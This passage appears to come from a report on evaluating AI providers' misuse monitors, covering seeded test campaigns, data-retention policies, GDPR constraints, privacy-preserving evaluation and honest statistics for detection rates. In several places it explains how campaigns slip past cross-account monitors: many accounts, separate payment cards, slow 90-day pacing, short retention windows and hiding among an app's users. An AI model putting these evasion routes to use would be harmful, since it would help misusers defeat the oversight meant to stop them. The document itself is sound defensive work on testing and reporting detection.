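Outsiders could run many useful tests without that knowledge. An independent organisation could recruit the teams, write the seeded campaigns, hold the list of accounts and publish the results, while the provider ran its detection system as usual. The organisation would need written permission to test, a guarantee that the provider wouldn't treat its accounts differently, and a record of every action the provider took against them. It could then compare the provider's list of detected campaigns with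 its own complete list to find the ones the provider missed.

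## What do privacy and retention limits let evaluators see?

Even a provider that welcomes outside testers can show them only the records it has kept and is allowed to share, and its monitor is similarly limited.

### What the companies keep

Retention rules differ between consumer products and the API, which lets a business's own software send requests to a model. The Claude rules below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* for businesses. OpenAI publishes its API rules in its developer documentation.

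| Records | How long the company keeps them | Rule as of |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer chats | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | July 2026 |
| Consumer chats that Anthropic may use for training | Up to 5 years, de-identified | July 2026 |
| Claude API requests and answers | Up to 30 days | June 2026 |
| Claude conversations flagged as violations | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 | July 2026 |
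| OpenAI API abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT consumer chats | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | 2025 |
| Gemini app chats | 18 months by default, up to 3 years after human review | 2025 |
| Gemini API abuse-monitoring logs | 55 days | 2025 |

Exceptions can override these periods, as in 2025, when a US court order in the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit made OpenAI keep deleted ChatGPT conversations for several months. The wording can also change. The June article allowed retention for up to 30 days, but in December 2026 Anthropic's *API and data retention* described API conversations as not retained by default, except with its most capable models. A tester should record which rule applied on the dates of the test.

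Old API records are distorted because providers keep flagged conversations longer than others. Six months after a campaign, the provider may still have the one session its monitor flagged, but not the five unflagged sessions around it. An evaluator who studied those records would conclude that campaigns are short and easy to spot.

### What zero retention leaves behind

Many businesses have an agreement for *zero data retention*, under which the provider doesn't store their requests or the model's answers after replying. Even under these agreements, Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, and as of September 2026 it also kept the results of its safety classifiers. Those results would hardly help in the cake example, because six questions that each look harmless leave six low scores and no text to compare.

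On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering standard zero retention for its most capable models, the Mythos class. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company would keep requests and answers for 30 days to catch attacks such as hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden prompt. By default no Anthropic staff could read the stored data, but a small group of approved reviewers could if, for example, an automated system flagged the content.

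Customers objected, and the policy lasted less than three months in that form. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that it had led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models. Both big providers have since turned to systems that analyse related requests automatically while the customer controls the stored text:

- OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing in August. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI's staff can't read the text even after an alert, unless the customer chooses to share it.
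- Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system in September. Automated monitors analyse a rolling window of traffic and send alerts to the customer, with no need for Anthropic's staff to review them. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use two of the models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with zero retention.

A single customer could therefore have had 30 days of stored history in the summer, none in the autumn, and a rolling window in its own storage after that. Recall measured in July would be a poor guide to recall on the same customer's traffic in October.

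OpenAI's documentation lists further variants as of November 2026. Under one, OpenAI stores encrypted logs that no human may review unless the law requires it. Under another, OpenAI staff may read content that classifiers flag. OpenAI can impose this second variant when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. An evaluator can therefore have very different evidence about two customers of the same model.

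### How the gaps change a test

A detection rate measured on retained consumer logs applies only to campaigns in those logs. Suppose a monitor catches 70% of test campaigns there, and 60% of real campaigns use consumer accounts. Overall recall could be from 42%, if the monitor catches none of the campaigns outside consumer accounts, to 82%, if it catches them all. The provider doesn't know the 60% share either, so the true range is wider.

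Businesses that serve many people through one account cause a different problem. Suppose a recipe app has 50,000 users, and one in a thousand asks each of the six cake questions in a given month. About 50 people ask each question, and the provider sees all six under a single account. A monitor that combined each account's questions would flag the app every month. If the provider exempted the app to stop these alarms, a real attacker could hide among its users.

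The app can help by sending a code for each user in an optional field that both companies' APIs provide. The code can be an opaque string rather than a name or email address. Anthropic also lets businesses create user profiles, which hold information about their end customers but no conversations, and keeps them until the business deletes them. These identifiers are only as reliable as the app's registration checks, because someone who signs up twice gets two codes. If every business generates its codes differently, the provider also can't tell when the recipe app and a shopping app share a user.

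Payment and device data don't fill this gap, because the payment card on the account belongs to the business and the requests usually arrive from its servers. The signals that helped Anthropic connect fraudulent accounts may exist only in the business's records.

A campaign can also leave records with several companies. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's agent platform, the cloud company holds the retained data, according to Anthropic's documentation. Neither announcement of the newer systems explains whether a monitor can combine evidence from two customers whose data is stored separately. A tester should plant some campaigns that cross such a boundary and report their results separately.

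Limits on human review affect the labels. Suppose a monitor sends customers 100 alerts, and they confirm 20, reject 50 and never answer the other 30. The share of correct alerts could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. The missing answers may not be random, since a customer might prefer not to admit to a breach, or might itself be the attacker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* also points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

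### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers providers that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Under Article 5, a provider may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them (*purpose limitation*). It may use only the data those purposes require (*data minimisation*), and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as they require (*storage limitation*). The regulation doesn't set a fixed retention period, but a provider must be able to justify the one it chooses.

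It also needs a legal basis, most plausibly *legitimate interests* under Article 6. The interest must be lawful, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people affected must not outweigh it. Detecting misuse is fairly likely to count as a lawful interest. The regulation's preamble lists fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, and in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, gave better threat detection as a possible example. The other two conditions are more open to dispute. No court seems to have decided whether a monitor for AI misuse may keep 90 days of everyone's conversations to find a few attackers.

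Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent, subject to safeguards. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can be such a decision when a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, the rule might still apply to a provider whose reviewer approves every ban the monitor recommends. It is unsettled whether losing an AI account is a significant enough effect, and the answer could be different for a hobbyist and for a freelancer whose work depends on the account.

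A replay in which nobody loses an account shouldn't raise the Article 22 problem, but the other duties still apply. The regulation treats further use of data for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose, with suitable safeguards. A company's test of its own product may or may not qualify. Anthropic describes itself in its documentation as a *data processor* for API customers, meaning it handles their data on their instructions. If it used that data for its own experiments, it could take on the legal duties of a *controller*, the party that decides why and how to use the data.

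### Testing with less exposure

An outside evaluator can learn a good deal without reading customers' conversations. The main methods hide different things.

| Method | What the evaluator can't see | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's code runs inside the provider | Individual conversations, and so the reasons for errors | Private text, if the code can copy it into the results |
| Aggregate results | Individual cases and small groups | One person's result, from comparing two totals |
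| Pseudonyms replace names and account numbers | Direct identity, and often similarities between identifiers | Identity, from the text or the timing |
| Synthetic logs | Real rare behaviour that the generator missed | Real details that the generator memorised |
| Automatic summaries of groups | Small groups and the order of events | Private details that the summariser failed to remove |

When the evaluator's code runs on the provider's systems, the evaluator has to trust that the provider supplied the right data. Seeded campaigns let the evaluator check this without seeing anyone else's data. If the evaluator's own accounts sent 400 requests on known dates and the code finds only 310 in the logs, the logs are incomplete.

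*Differential privacy* can protect totals by adding random noise, chosen so that the published result would be nearly as likely if any one person's data were missing. An error of about three accounts would hardly matter in a count of 7,000 false alarms, but it would overwhelm a count of two in a small company. Recall needs no noise if the published count includes only the testers' own campaigns, which contain nobody's private data.

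With a cross-account monitor, removing one honest baker from the logs could drop a group below the threshold for review, which might also clear five other bakers. The total would then change by six, so the noise has to cover the largest effect that one person's data could have on everyone's results.

Pseudonyms can damage evidence a test is meant to measure. If a provider replaces each internet address with a random code, an evaluator can still see that two accounts share an address, but not that two addresses are adjacent on the same network. Codes that preserve such relations make it easier to link records, but also to re-identify innocent people. Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data is still personal data for a provider that can reverse the codes.

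Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, summarises conversations in groups. A language model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and software groups conversations with similar features. The model then writes a title and a summary for each group, leaving out private details. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, and the model checks for private information that got through. Anthropic reported that Clio exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

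The minimum group size protects individuals but hides small campaigns. If one person asks six cake questions from three accounts, the questions will either be too few to form a group or be grouped with many questions from honest bakers. Clio is therefore better at finding new kinds of large-scale abuse than at measuring recall for small campaigns.

Google researchers followed in 2025 with Urania, which produces similar summaries with a formal guarantee of differential privacy, which Clio's practical safeguards didn't provide. The 2026 systems from OpenAI and Anthropic use automated reading for enforcement. They can raise an alert about a particular customer, which summaries of large groups aren't designed to do.

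### Putting a price on the limits

A *retention replay test* could measure how much detection a provider loses by keeping less data. The evaluator runs the same labelled campaigns and background traffic through one monitor, first with 7 days of history, then with 30 and 90. At each length, the evaluator also removes one identifier at a time, such as the end-user code, payment card or device. The invented results below show how to read such a test.

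| History | Identifiers | Campaigns caught, of 200 | Benign accounts flagged, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Account | 70 (35%) | 40 |
| 30 days | Account | 96 (48%) | 70 |
| 90 days | Account | 104 (52%) | 130 |
| 30 days | Account and end-user code | 118 (59%) | 55 |
| 30 days | Account, end-user code and payment card | 131 (65.5%) | 90 |

Here, with 60 more days of history, the monitor catches eight more campaigns, but on a service with 10 million benign accounts it also flags 6,000 more honest customers. With 30 days of history plus the end-user code, it catches 22 more campaigns and flags fewer honest customers, because it can tell an app's users apart. This provider should ask for the code before more history.

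Every version faces the same campaigns, so the evaluator can see which campaigns had different results. The eight extra catches might be the net of 14 new catches and six new misses, where old requests crowded out recent evidence. If the longer history made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 12% of the time, so the gain could be luck. The evaluator should also repeat the comparison with each version tuned to the same false-positive rate, since a longer history may just make the monitor raise alarms more readily.

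Several details could spoil the test:

- The campaigns must last for different lengths of time. If all of them finish within five days, 90 days of history will look worthless, and a test made up only of slowly paced campaigns would exaggerate its value.
- Every version needs a full memory at the start, which means recording 90 days of background before the first campaign.
- The evaluator must remove an identifier before the monitor forms its groups. Hiding payment cards afterwards leaves in place the links that the cards created.
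- Each version should keep the sessions that it flagged itself, since providers keep flagged content longer. Otherwise the shorter histories will look worse than they would be in practice.
- Some simulated users should delete their chats, with the provider's actual delay before the text disappears.

The 90-day version is the hardest to run because a provider that deletes logs after 30 days doesn't have the data. Keeping everyone's conversations longer just to test whether longer retention is useful would raise the same legal problem that the test is supposed to help resolve. Paid volunteers who agree to longer storage could supply the background conversations instead, though they may behave differently from other customers.

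The test could also include a version that deletes the text after seven days but keeps a short record for 90 days, such as the row of 1s and 0s that Magnet keeps for each user. If this version caught nearly as many campaigns as one with 90 days of text, the provider would have little reason to keep the text longer than seven days. The row is still sensitive because it records that someone asked about part of a dangerous task, and it can't help detect attacks that nobody had listed when the provider deleted the text.

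### How far should linkage go?

Anthropic argues that providers must store data long enough to compare it across time and accounts. Some incidents it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. Such theft is hard to notice without a history of normal activity, so linkage protects these customers too. Linkage can also protect honest users from false alarms, as the end-user code does in the invented results, and it lets a provider ban one user of an app instead of cutting off the whole business.

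One argument against linking accounts more widely is that a monitor will link some people by mistake, and each weak identifier a provider adds increases their number. Stored conversations can also be stolen or used as evidence in a lawsuit, and a company that collects identifiers for safety may later use them for other purposes. Careful attackers can avoid being linked by buying separate payment cards and devices, but most honest people don't try to hide, so wider linkage could expose honest users more thoroughly than the attackers it is meant to find.

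A strict retention rule can also drive customers away. In a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic expected the 30-day rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". If those customers move to a provider that monitors less, the first provider's recall may rise while fewer campaigns are caught overall.

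The case for linkage seems strongest for opaque codes that work within one business's service, because they reveal little and prevent some false alarms. It is weaker for pooling payment and device data across many businesses, where a single mistake could lock someone out of all of them. The case for longer retention falls somewhere in between, and the value of keeping data longer has to be measured. Neither company's announcement of its new system gives a recall figure for any length of history, so customers can't judge how much keeping 30 days of their data would improve detection.

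## What detection rate can honestly be claimed?

Once a provider has run a test, it still has to decide what to count. Take a campaign that uses 20 accounts and a monitor that flags each account with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that it flags at least one is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18.2\%$$

If the provider then bans that one account, it may remove only a twentieth of the campaign.

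Across 100 such campaigns, with 2,000 accounts in all, the monitor flags 20 accounts on average, and about 18 campaigns have at least one flag. If the provider bans only the flagged accounts, it probably stops none of the campaigns. It could correctly report a detection rate of 1%, 18% or 0%, depending on whether it counts accounts flagged, campaigns with at least one flag, or campaigns stopped.

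A provider should therefore report three rates:

- *Accounts flagged* is the share of the attackers' accounts that the monitor flags.
- *Campaigns recognised* is the share of campaigns that the provider identifies as a single operation, under a stated rule such as linking at least half of the accounts in one case.
- *Campaigns stopped in time* is the share in which the provider shuts the attacker out before they have what they need.

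The 65.8% recall that Brown and colleagues measured in mass traffic is closest to the 18% in the example, but it is none of these rates exactly, because a campaign counted as detected if just one of its requests was denied.

The rule for when a flag must occur to count can change the detection rate just as much. When Pramod and colleagues counted only first flags inside the harm window, most monitors' detection rates fell by roughly half or more, so anyone reporting a rate has to say whether early flags count.

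False positives also need separate rates for refusals and account losses. A customer may lose a minute to an unnecessary refusal but months of work if they lose their account, so a single rate covering both is a poor measure of the harm to honest users.

### How much can 50 campaigns show?

Brown and colleagues used 50 attack tasks. Since 65.8% of 50 isn't a whole number, this example uses 33 campaigns caught out of 50, or 66%. Another 50 campaigns of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different result, and a 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

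A good choice for small tests is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of campaigns caught, $n$ is the number of campaigns, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 33 of 50, the interval runs from about 52% to 78%. This result would not show that a provider had kept a promise to catch at least 60% of such campaigns. At the same 66% recall, the provider would need about 260 separate campaigns to raise the lower end to 60%.

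The more familiar textbook formula adds and subtracts $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ from the observed rate $\hat p$. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula on simulated results with known success rates. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead.

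The textbook formula fails when a monitor catches everything. In the two-month red-team exercise, the monitor caught all 29 sessions in which a tester split a task within one conversation. With $\hat p=1$, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, but 29 successes can't prove that the monitor is perfect. A lower bound can instead be calculated directly. A monitor with a true rate of 90% would catch 29 in a row with a probability of $0.9^{29}$, or about 4.7%. Lower rates would make that result even less likely, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 90%.

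Even that bound holds only if the 29 sessions were independent, but they came from at most six people. If each tester kept repeating one method, the sessions might provide only as much evidence as six independent trials, and the lower bound would fall to about 61%.

Repeated runs create the same problem. Brown and colleagues ran their 50 attack tasks against five different samples of benign traffic. Counting these as 250 independent campaigns would give an interval of 60% to 72%, about half as wide as it should be. The formula for repeated observations gives $250/(1+4\rho)$ independent results, where $\rho$ now measures how similar a campaign's results are from run to run. If every campaign always has the same outcome, $\rho$ is 1 and there are only 50 independent results. If $\rho$ is 0.5, there are about 83, and the interval is roughly 55% to 75%.

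Five runs give a better estimate of the monitor's performance on these 50 campaigns. They add much less information about other campaigns, because the choice of these 50 was partly luck. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of test questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. It finds that intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the luck in which questions were chosen, and that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

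Campaigns can also resemble each other without being copies. In a test with 40 versions of one break-in and ten unrelated fraud schemes, a simple average would mostly measure performance on the break-in. Sun and colleagues avoid this by averaging within each family of tasks, then across families. The interval should likewise be based on variation between families rather than between tasks.

The 52% to 78% interval applies to security exercises like the 50 in the test, and it covers only the chance variation from sampling them. It does not account for the possibility that real attackers behave differently. A larger test of the same kind would narrow the interval without making it more relevant to real attackers.

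### Which attackers are in the average?

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of careless attackers, 60% of moderately careful ones and 5% of very careful ones. Its average recall depends on how common each type is.

| Assumed mix of careless, moderate and very careful attackers | Average recall |
|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 85% |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 39.5% |

A provider's own case files can't show which mix is right, because they contain mostly the attackers it is good at catching.

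If the provider reports recall for each attacker type, readers can work out the average for any mix they think likely. The provider should also state the lowest recall, which is 5% here. Recall for any mix of the three types will be at least that high, as long as real attackers resemble one of them.

Reporting by type also affects the design of the test. If a team ran 60 campaigns in the proportions 80/15/5, only three would imitate very careful attackers. With 20 campaigns of each type, catching one of the 20 very careful attackers gives an interval of about 1% to 24% for the detection rate, which is still wide but enough to conclude that the monitor misses most of them.

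The lowest of many noisy scores is partly bad luck. If a monitor's true detection rate were 60% for each of ten types of campaign, and the team tested each type with 20 campaigns, the lowest score would typically be about 45%. The team can run new campaigns of the lowest-scoring type and report both results.

Averages over tasks have the same weakness as averages over attackers. A monitor that gives no protection against one dangerous task can still have a good average, so a provider worried about a few severe harms should report detection rates for those separately.

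### Ten campaigns in a million conversations

A monitor can have good recall and a low false-positive rate, yet nearly all its alarms can still be false. Axelsson explained why for the older field of network security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

He begins with a disease that one person in 10,000 has and a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for healthy and sick people alike. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. People tend to overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*.

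For intrusion detection, let $I$ stand for an intrusion and $A$ for an alarm. The probability that an alarm is right is

$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(\neg I)\,P(A\mid \neg I)}$$

Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million show signs of one. If the detector finds every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are right. If it finds 70% of intrusions, the share falls only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, just 2% of alarms are right even with perfect detection. The share of alarms that are right therefore depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate.

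The same reasoning applies to a cross-session monitor. Suppose that ten campaigns are hidden among a million benign conversations, and that the monitor performs as it did in the agent study, with 65.8% campaign recall and a false-positive rate of 1.47% of conversations. It would catch about 6.6 campaigns and wrongly flag 14,700 conversations. Even with 100% recall, it would raise the same number of false alarms. If each caught campaign produced one alert, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 150,000, over 2,000 times lower, for half of the alerts to be right.

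Nobody knows whether ten campaigns per million conversations is realistic. The example also assumes that the study's results would hold with far more innocent users per attacker. This is optimistic, because the monitor's advantage shrank as the amount of background traffic grew. The estimated number of false alarms is more reliable than the rest of the calculation because it hardly depends on the number of attackers.

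A rate of 1.47% is hard to judge partly because it sounds low. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that people in his field still don't clearly understand what a low false-alarm rate is, more than 20 years after Axelsson's paper. The provider can make a percentage easier to judge by converting it into flags per day.

The rarity of misuse also makes some impressive-sounding claims meaningless. If each of the ten campaigns consists of six conversations, 99.994% of all conversations are benign. A monitor that never raised an alarm would therefore be "99.99% accurate", and a provider could truthfully add that 99.99% of the conversations the monitor didn't flag were harmless.

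### What reviewers can handle

The monitor in the agent study refuses requests automatically, so no one would need to read its 14,700 false flags. A provider that wants to link accounts and ban them usually needs human reviewers. Anthropic, for example, says it enforces its usage policy with both automated systems and human review.

If a million conversations is one day's traffic and each flag takes five minutes to review, reviewing all 14,700 flags takes about 153 eight-hour shifts. Suppose the provider has enough staff to review only 200 flags a day, or about 1.4% of them, and picks them at random. If each campaign the detector catches has one flagged conversation, reviewers find on average about 0.09 of the ten campaigns per day, which lowers recall from 65.8% to less than 1%.

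The provider has several ways to narrow this gap, each with a drawback that a test should measure. One is to raise the alarm threshold until only 200 benign conversations in a million are flagged. That is a false-positive rate of 0.02%, about 70 times lower than 1.47%, and the monitor's recall at that threshold could be far below 65.8%. The provider should report recall at a threshold that produces no more flags than it has the capacity to review. Pramod and colleagues also treat the threshold as something to adjust to the capacity for human review, but their tests allow up to 10% of benign conversations to be flagged, or 100,000 in a million.

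A second model could check the flags before people do. If it dismissed 99% of the false flags and kept 90% of the flagged campaigns, 147 false flags and about six campaigns would remain, which 200 reviews a day could cover. Recall would be about 59%. This works only if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the monitor. If both tend to mistake security students for attackers, the second model will send reviewers many flags it should dismiss.

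The provider could also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper on the same base-rate problem, points out that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for responding to them. A simple version for AI accounts would start a review only after a second flag. If errors are independent and 1.47% of benign conversations are flagged, a benign account with ten conversations has a 13.8% chance of at least one false flag, but only a 0.9% chance of two or more. The rule would save a lot of work, but an account monitor using it would miss any attacker who never uses an account for more than one conversation.

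Anthropic can run several classifiers at the same time, each for a particular kind of harm. Ten classifiers that each wrongly flag 0.1% of conversations could together wrongly flag almost 1%. If one team reviews all the flags, it can spend only part of its time on those from a cross-session monitor. An evaluator who tests the monitor alone, with the whole team available, will overestimate how much misuse the provider can detect on a normal day.

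Too many false alarms may also make people look less carefully. Axelsson assumed that a security officer could tolerate about half of all alarms being false. He thought even this was optimistic, because research on operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would have stopped trusting the device by then. He knew of no similar experiments in computer security. A seeded campaign can provide this evidence if it runs while the queue is as full as usual.

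### Which claims need which evidence?

The table ranks five claims by how much evidence they need, starting with the easiest to support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor finds this known pattern | A clean replay of a past campaign | Whether it finds any other pattern |
| It beats another monitor in this simulation | Both monitors on the same campaigns and traffic, at equal false-positive rates | Whether the ranking holds for other attackers |
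| It withstood this red team at this cost | Records of the team's time, money, accounts and results | What richer, more patient or more skilled attackers could do |
| The provider found this share of seeded campaigns | A complete list of the seeds, held outside the detection team | How it does against attackers nobody imitated |
| The provider catches this share of real attackers | A complete list of real campaigns, or a representative sample | Little, if such a list existed |

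For a known pattern, a yes or no for each campaign is enough. Providers should avoid turning these answers into a percentage, because a result like nine out of ten past cases could be mistaken for a detection rate. Anthropic's statement in its September 2026 report that it disrupted the activity "in each case" is not a detection rate either.

Claims of improvement need a comparison. OpenAI, for instance, says that for Astra it made its safeguards better at handling context from several conversations. To support such a claim, a provider could run the old and new safeguards on the same campaigns.

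Even a fair comparison can be inconclusive when the test is small. In the agent study, at the same false-positive rate, the cross-account monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and the standard monitor caught 55%, a difference of five or six campaigns out of 50. Suppose the cross-account monitor caught everything the standard one did, plus five more. If the two were equally good, chance would still produce a split as uneven as five to none about 6% of the time. If each monitor caught some campaigns that the other missed, chance would produce a five-campaign gap more often. The cross-account monitor also did better in other settings, which makes its advantage more believable, but those settings used the same 50 attack tasks.

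A claim that a system withstood a red team should state how much effort the attacks took, because "withstood" could mean that the testers gave up after a few hours. If 18 independent teams each spent three weeks and none succeeded, the upper 95% confidence bound on the success rate of similar teams would still be about 15%. If some succeeded, the provider can report how many hours and accounts the fastest team needed.

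The safety case by Clymer and colleagues sets further conditions for such a claim. The harmful requests have to represent what attackers would ask, the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in use, and the model has to behave in the test as it would with customers. The developer also trains its safeguards on the red team's requests only through its ordinary process for fixing weaknesses, because otherwise the safeguards might work only against that team. The argument covers one kind of attacker and one route to harm. It forecasts the risk only a month ahead, with continued testing, and a detection claim should also have an expiry date.

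Clymer and colleagues call their numerical risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that overly cautious tests may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. The AI Security Institute, which contributed to the work, hopes developers will eventually set performance thresholds that safeguards must meet before a model's release. If they do, the lower end of the interval should have to meet the threshold. Otherwise a developer could pass by running a small test and getting lucky.

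Seeded campaigns support the strongest claim a provider can normally make, because they test the working system, including its reviewers, in real traffic. But the claim covers only campaigns that resemble the seeds.

### Why the share of real attackers stays unknown

A provider doesn't know how many attackers it misses. Capture-recapture can estimate the number from the overlap between two detection sources, but only with assumptions about the campaigns that both missed. Even a complete search of the logs won't reveal the number if the provider can't link the accounts in each campaign. The share of real attackers caught can also change over time, because attackers who learn what the monitor catches may stop doing it.

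A provider can sometimes calculate a maximum for its monitor's recall, the share of campaigns it detects. Suppose the monitor found 60 campaigns in a year and outsiders found 20, including eight the monitor had missed. At least 68 campaigns then existed, so recall was at most 60/68, or 88%. This assumes only that all 68 were real, separate campaigns on the provider's service. The provider can't calculate a minimum in the same way, because the number of undiscovered campaigns has no known upper limit.

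Occasionally an outside record might provide a complete list for one group of attackers. If police seized an account reseller's computers and found records of 80 campaigns, 12 of which the provider had detected, the provider could report that it had caught 15% of the campaigns in those records, with an interval of 9% to 24%. These would be real attackers, and the provider's own monitor would not have selected them. But they would all be customers of one reseller careless enough to get caught, and attackers who opened their own accounts might be easier or harder to find.

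Nearly every provider should therefore say that it doesn't know what share of real attackers it catches. This is not an admission of failure, because it is as true of providers with excellent monitors as of those with poor ones.

### A misleading claim, rewritten

Suppose a provider announces, "Our monitor detects 85% of misuse campaigns, with a false-positive rate of only 0.2%." In this hypothetical example, the claim is based on a well-designed test. Four outside teams ran 60 seeded campaigns, each of which needed 20 answers to reach its goal.

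| Type of campaign | Accounts flagged | Campaigns recognised | Campaigns stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, one week | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 (95%, interval 76–99%) | 16 of 20 (80%, interval 58–92%) |
| Five accounts, one week | 48 of 100 | 12 of 20 (60%, interval 39–78%) | 7 of 20 (35%, interval 18–57%) |
| Twenty accounts, 90 days | 11 of 400 | 1 of 20 (5%, interval 1–24%) | 0 of 20 (0%, interval 0–16%) |

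The provider got its 85% detection rate by assuming that 80% of attackers use one account, 15% use five and 5% use twenty. It took these shares from accounts it had already banned. With the same shares, it stopped 69% of campaigns in time. With shares of 20%, 30% and 50%, it stopped 26.5% in time. The 0.2% was the share of ordinary requests that the monitor flagged, and those requests did not include any from customers with a legitimate need for the same help as the attackers.

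An honest statement would include the table of results and the following details.

| Item | What the provider should state |
|---|---|
| Unit | A campaign counts as recognised if reviewers link at least half of its original accounts in one case. It counts as stopped in time if the testers never obtain all 20 answers. |
| Tested population | Four outside teams ran 20 campaigns of each type in live traffic between March and May, against version 4 of the monitor. |
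| Linkage assumption | The monitor could use payment cards and end-user codes, but had no list of test accounts. The accounts in each 20-account campaign had different cards. |
| Memory | The monitor kept 30 days of activity, so it never had a whole 90-day campaign in view. |
| False positives | The monitor flagged 0.2% of ordinary requests, 6% of matched benign requests, and 4% of benign accounts at least once in 90 days. Two of 200 honest participants lost their accounts. |
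| Timing | In the median recognised campaign, the testers had nine of the 20 answers when reviewers linked the accounts. |
| Interval | The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals for campaigns of each type. They treat campaigns as independent, although only four teams wrote them, so the real uncertainty is larger. |
| Response to bans | Testers could buy new accounts for $20 each and usually returned within a day. |
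| Exclusions | The test left out customers with zero data retention, attackers with stolen identities, and campaigns that also used other companies' models. It does not estimate the share of real attackers that the provider catches. |

This is too long for an announcement, but a shorter version can also be honest: "In a three-month live test, we stopped 16 of 20 campaigns that used one account, 7 of 20 that used five, and none of 20 that used twenty."
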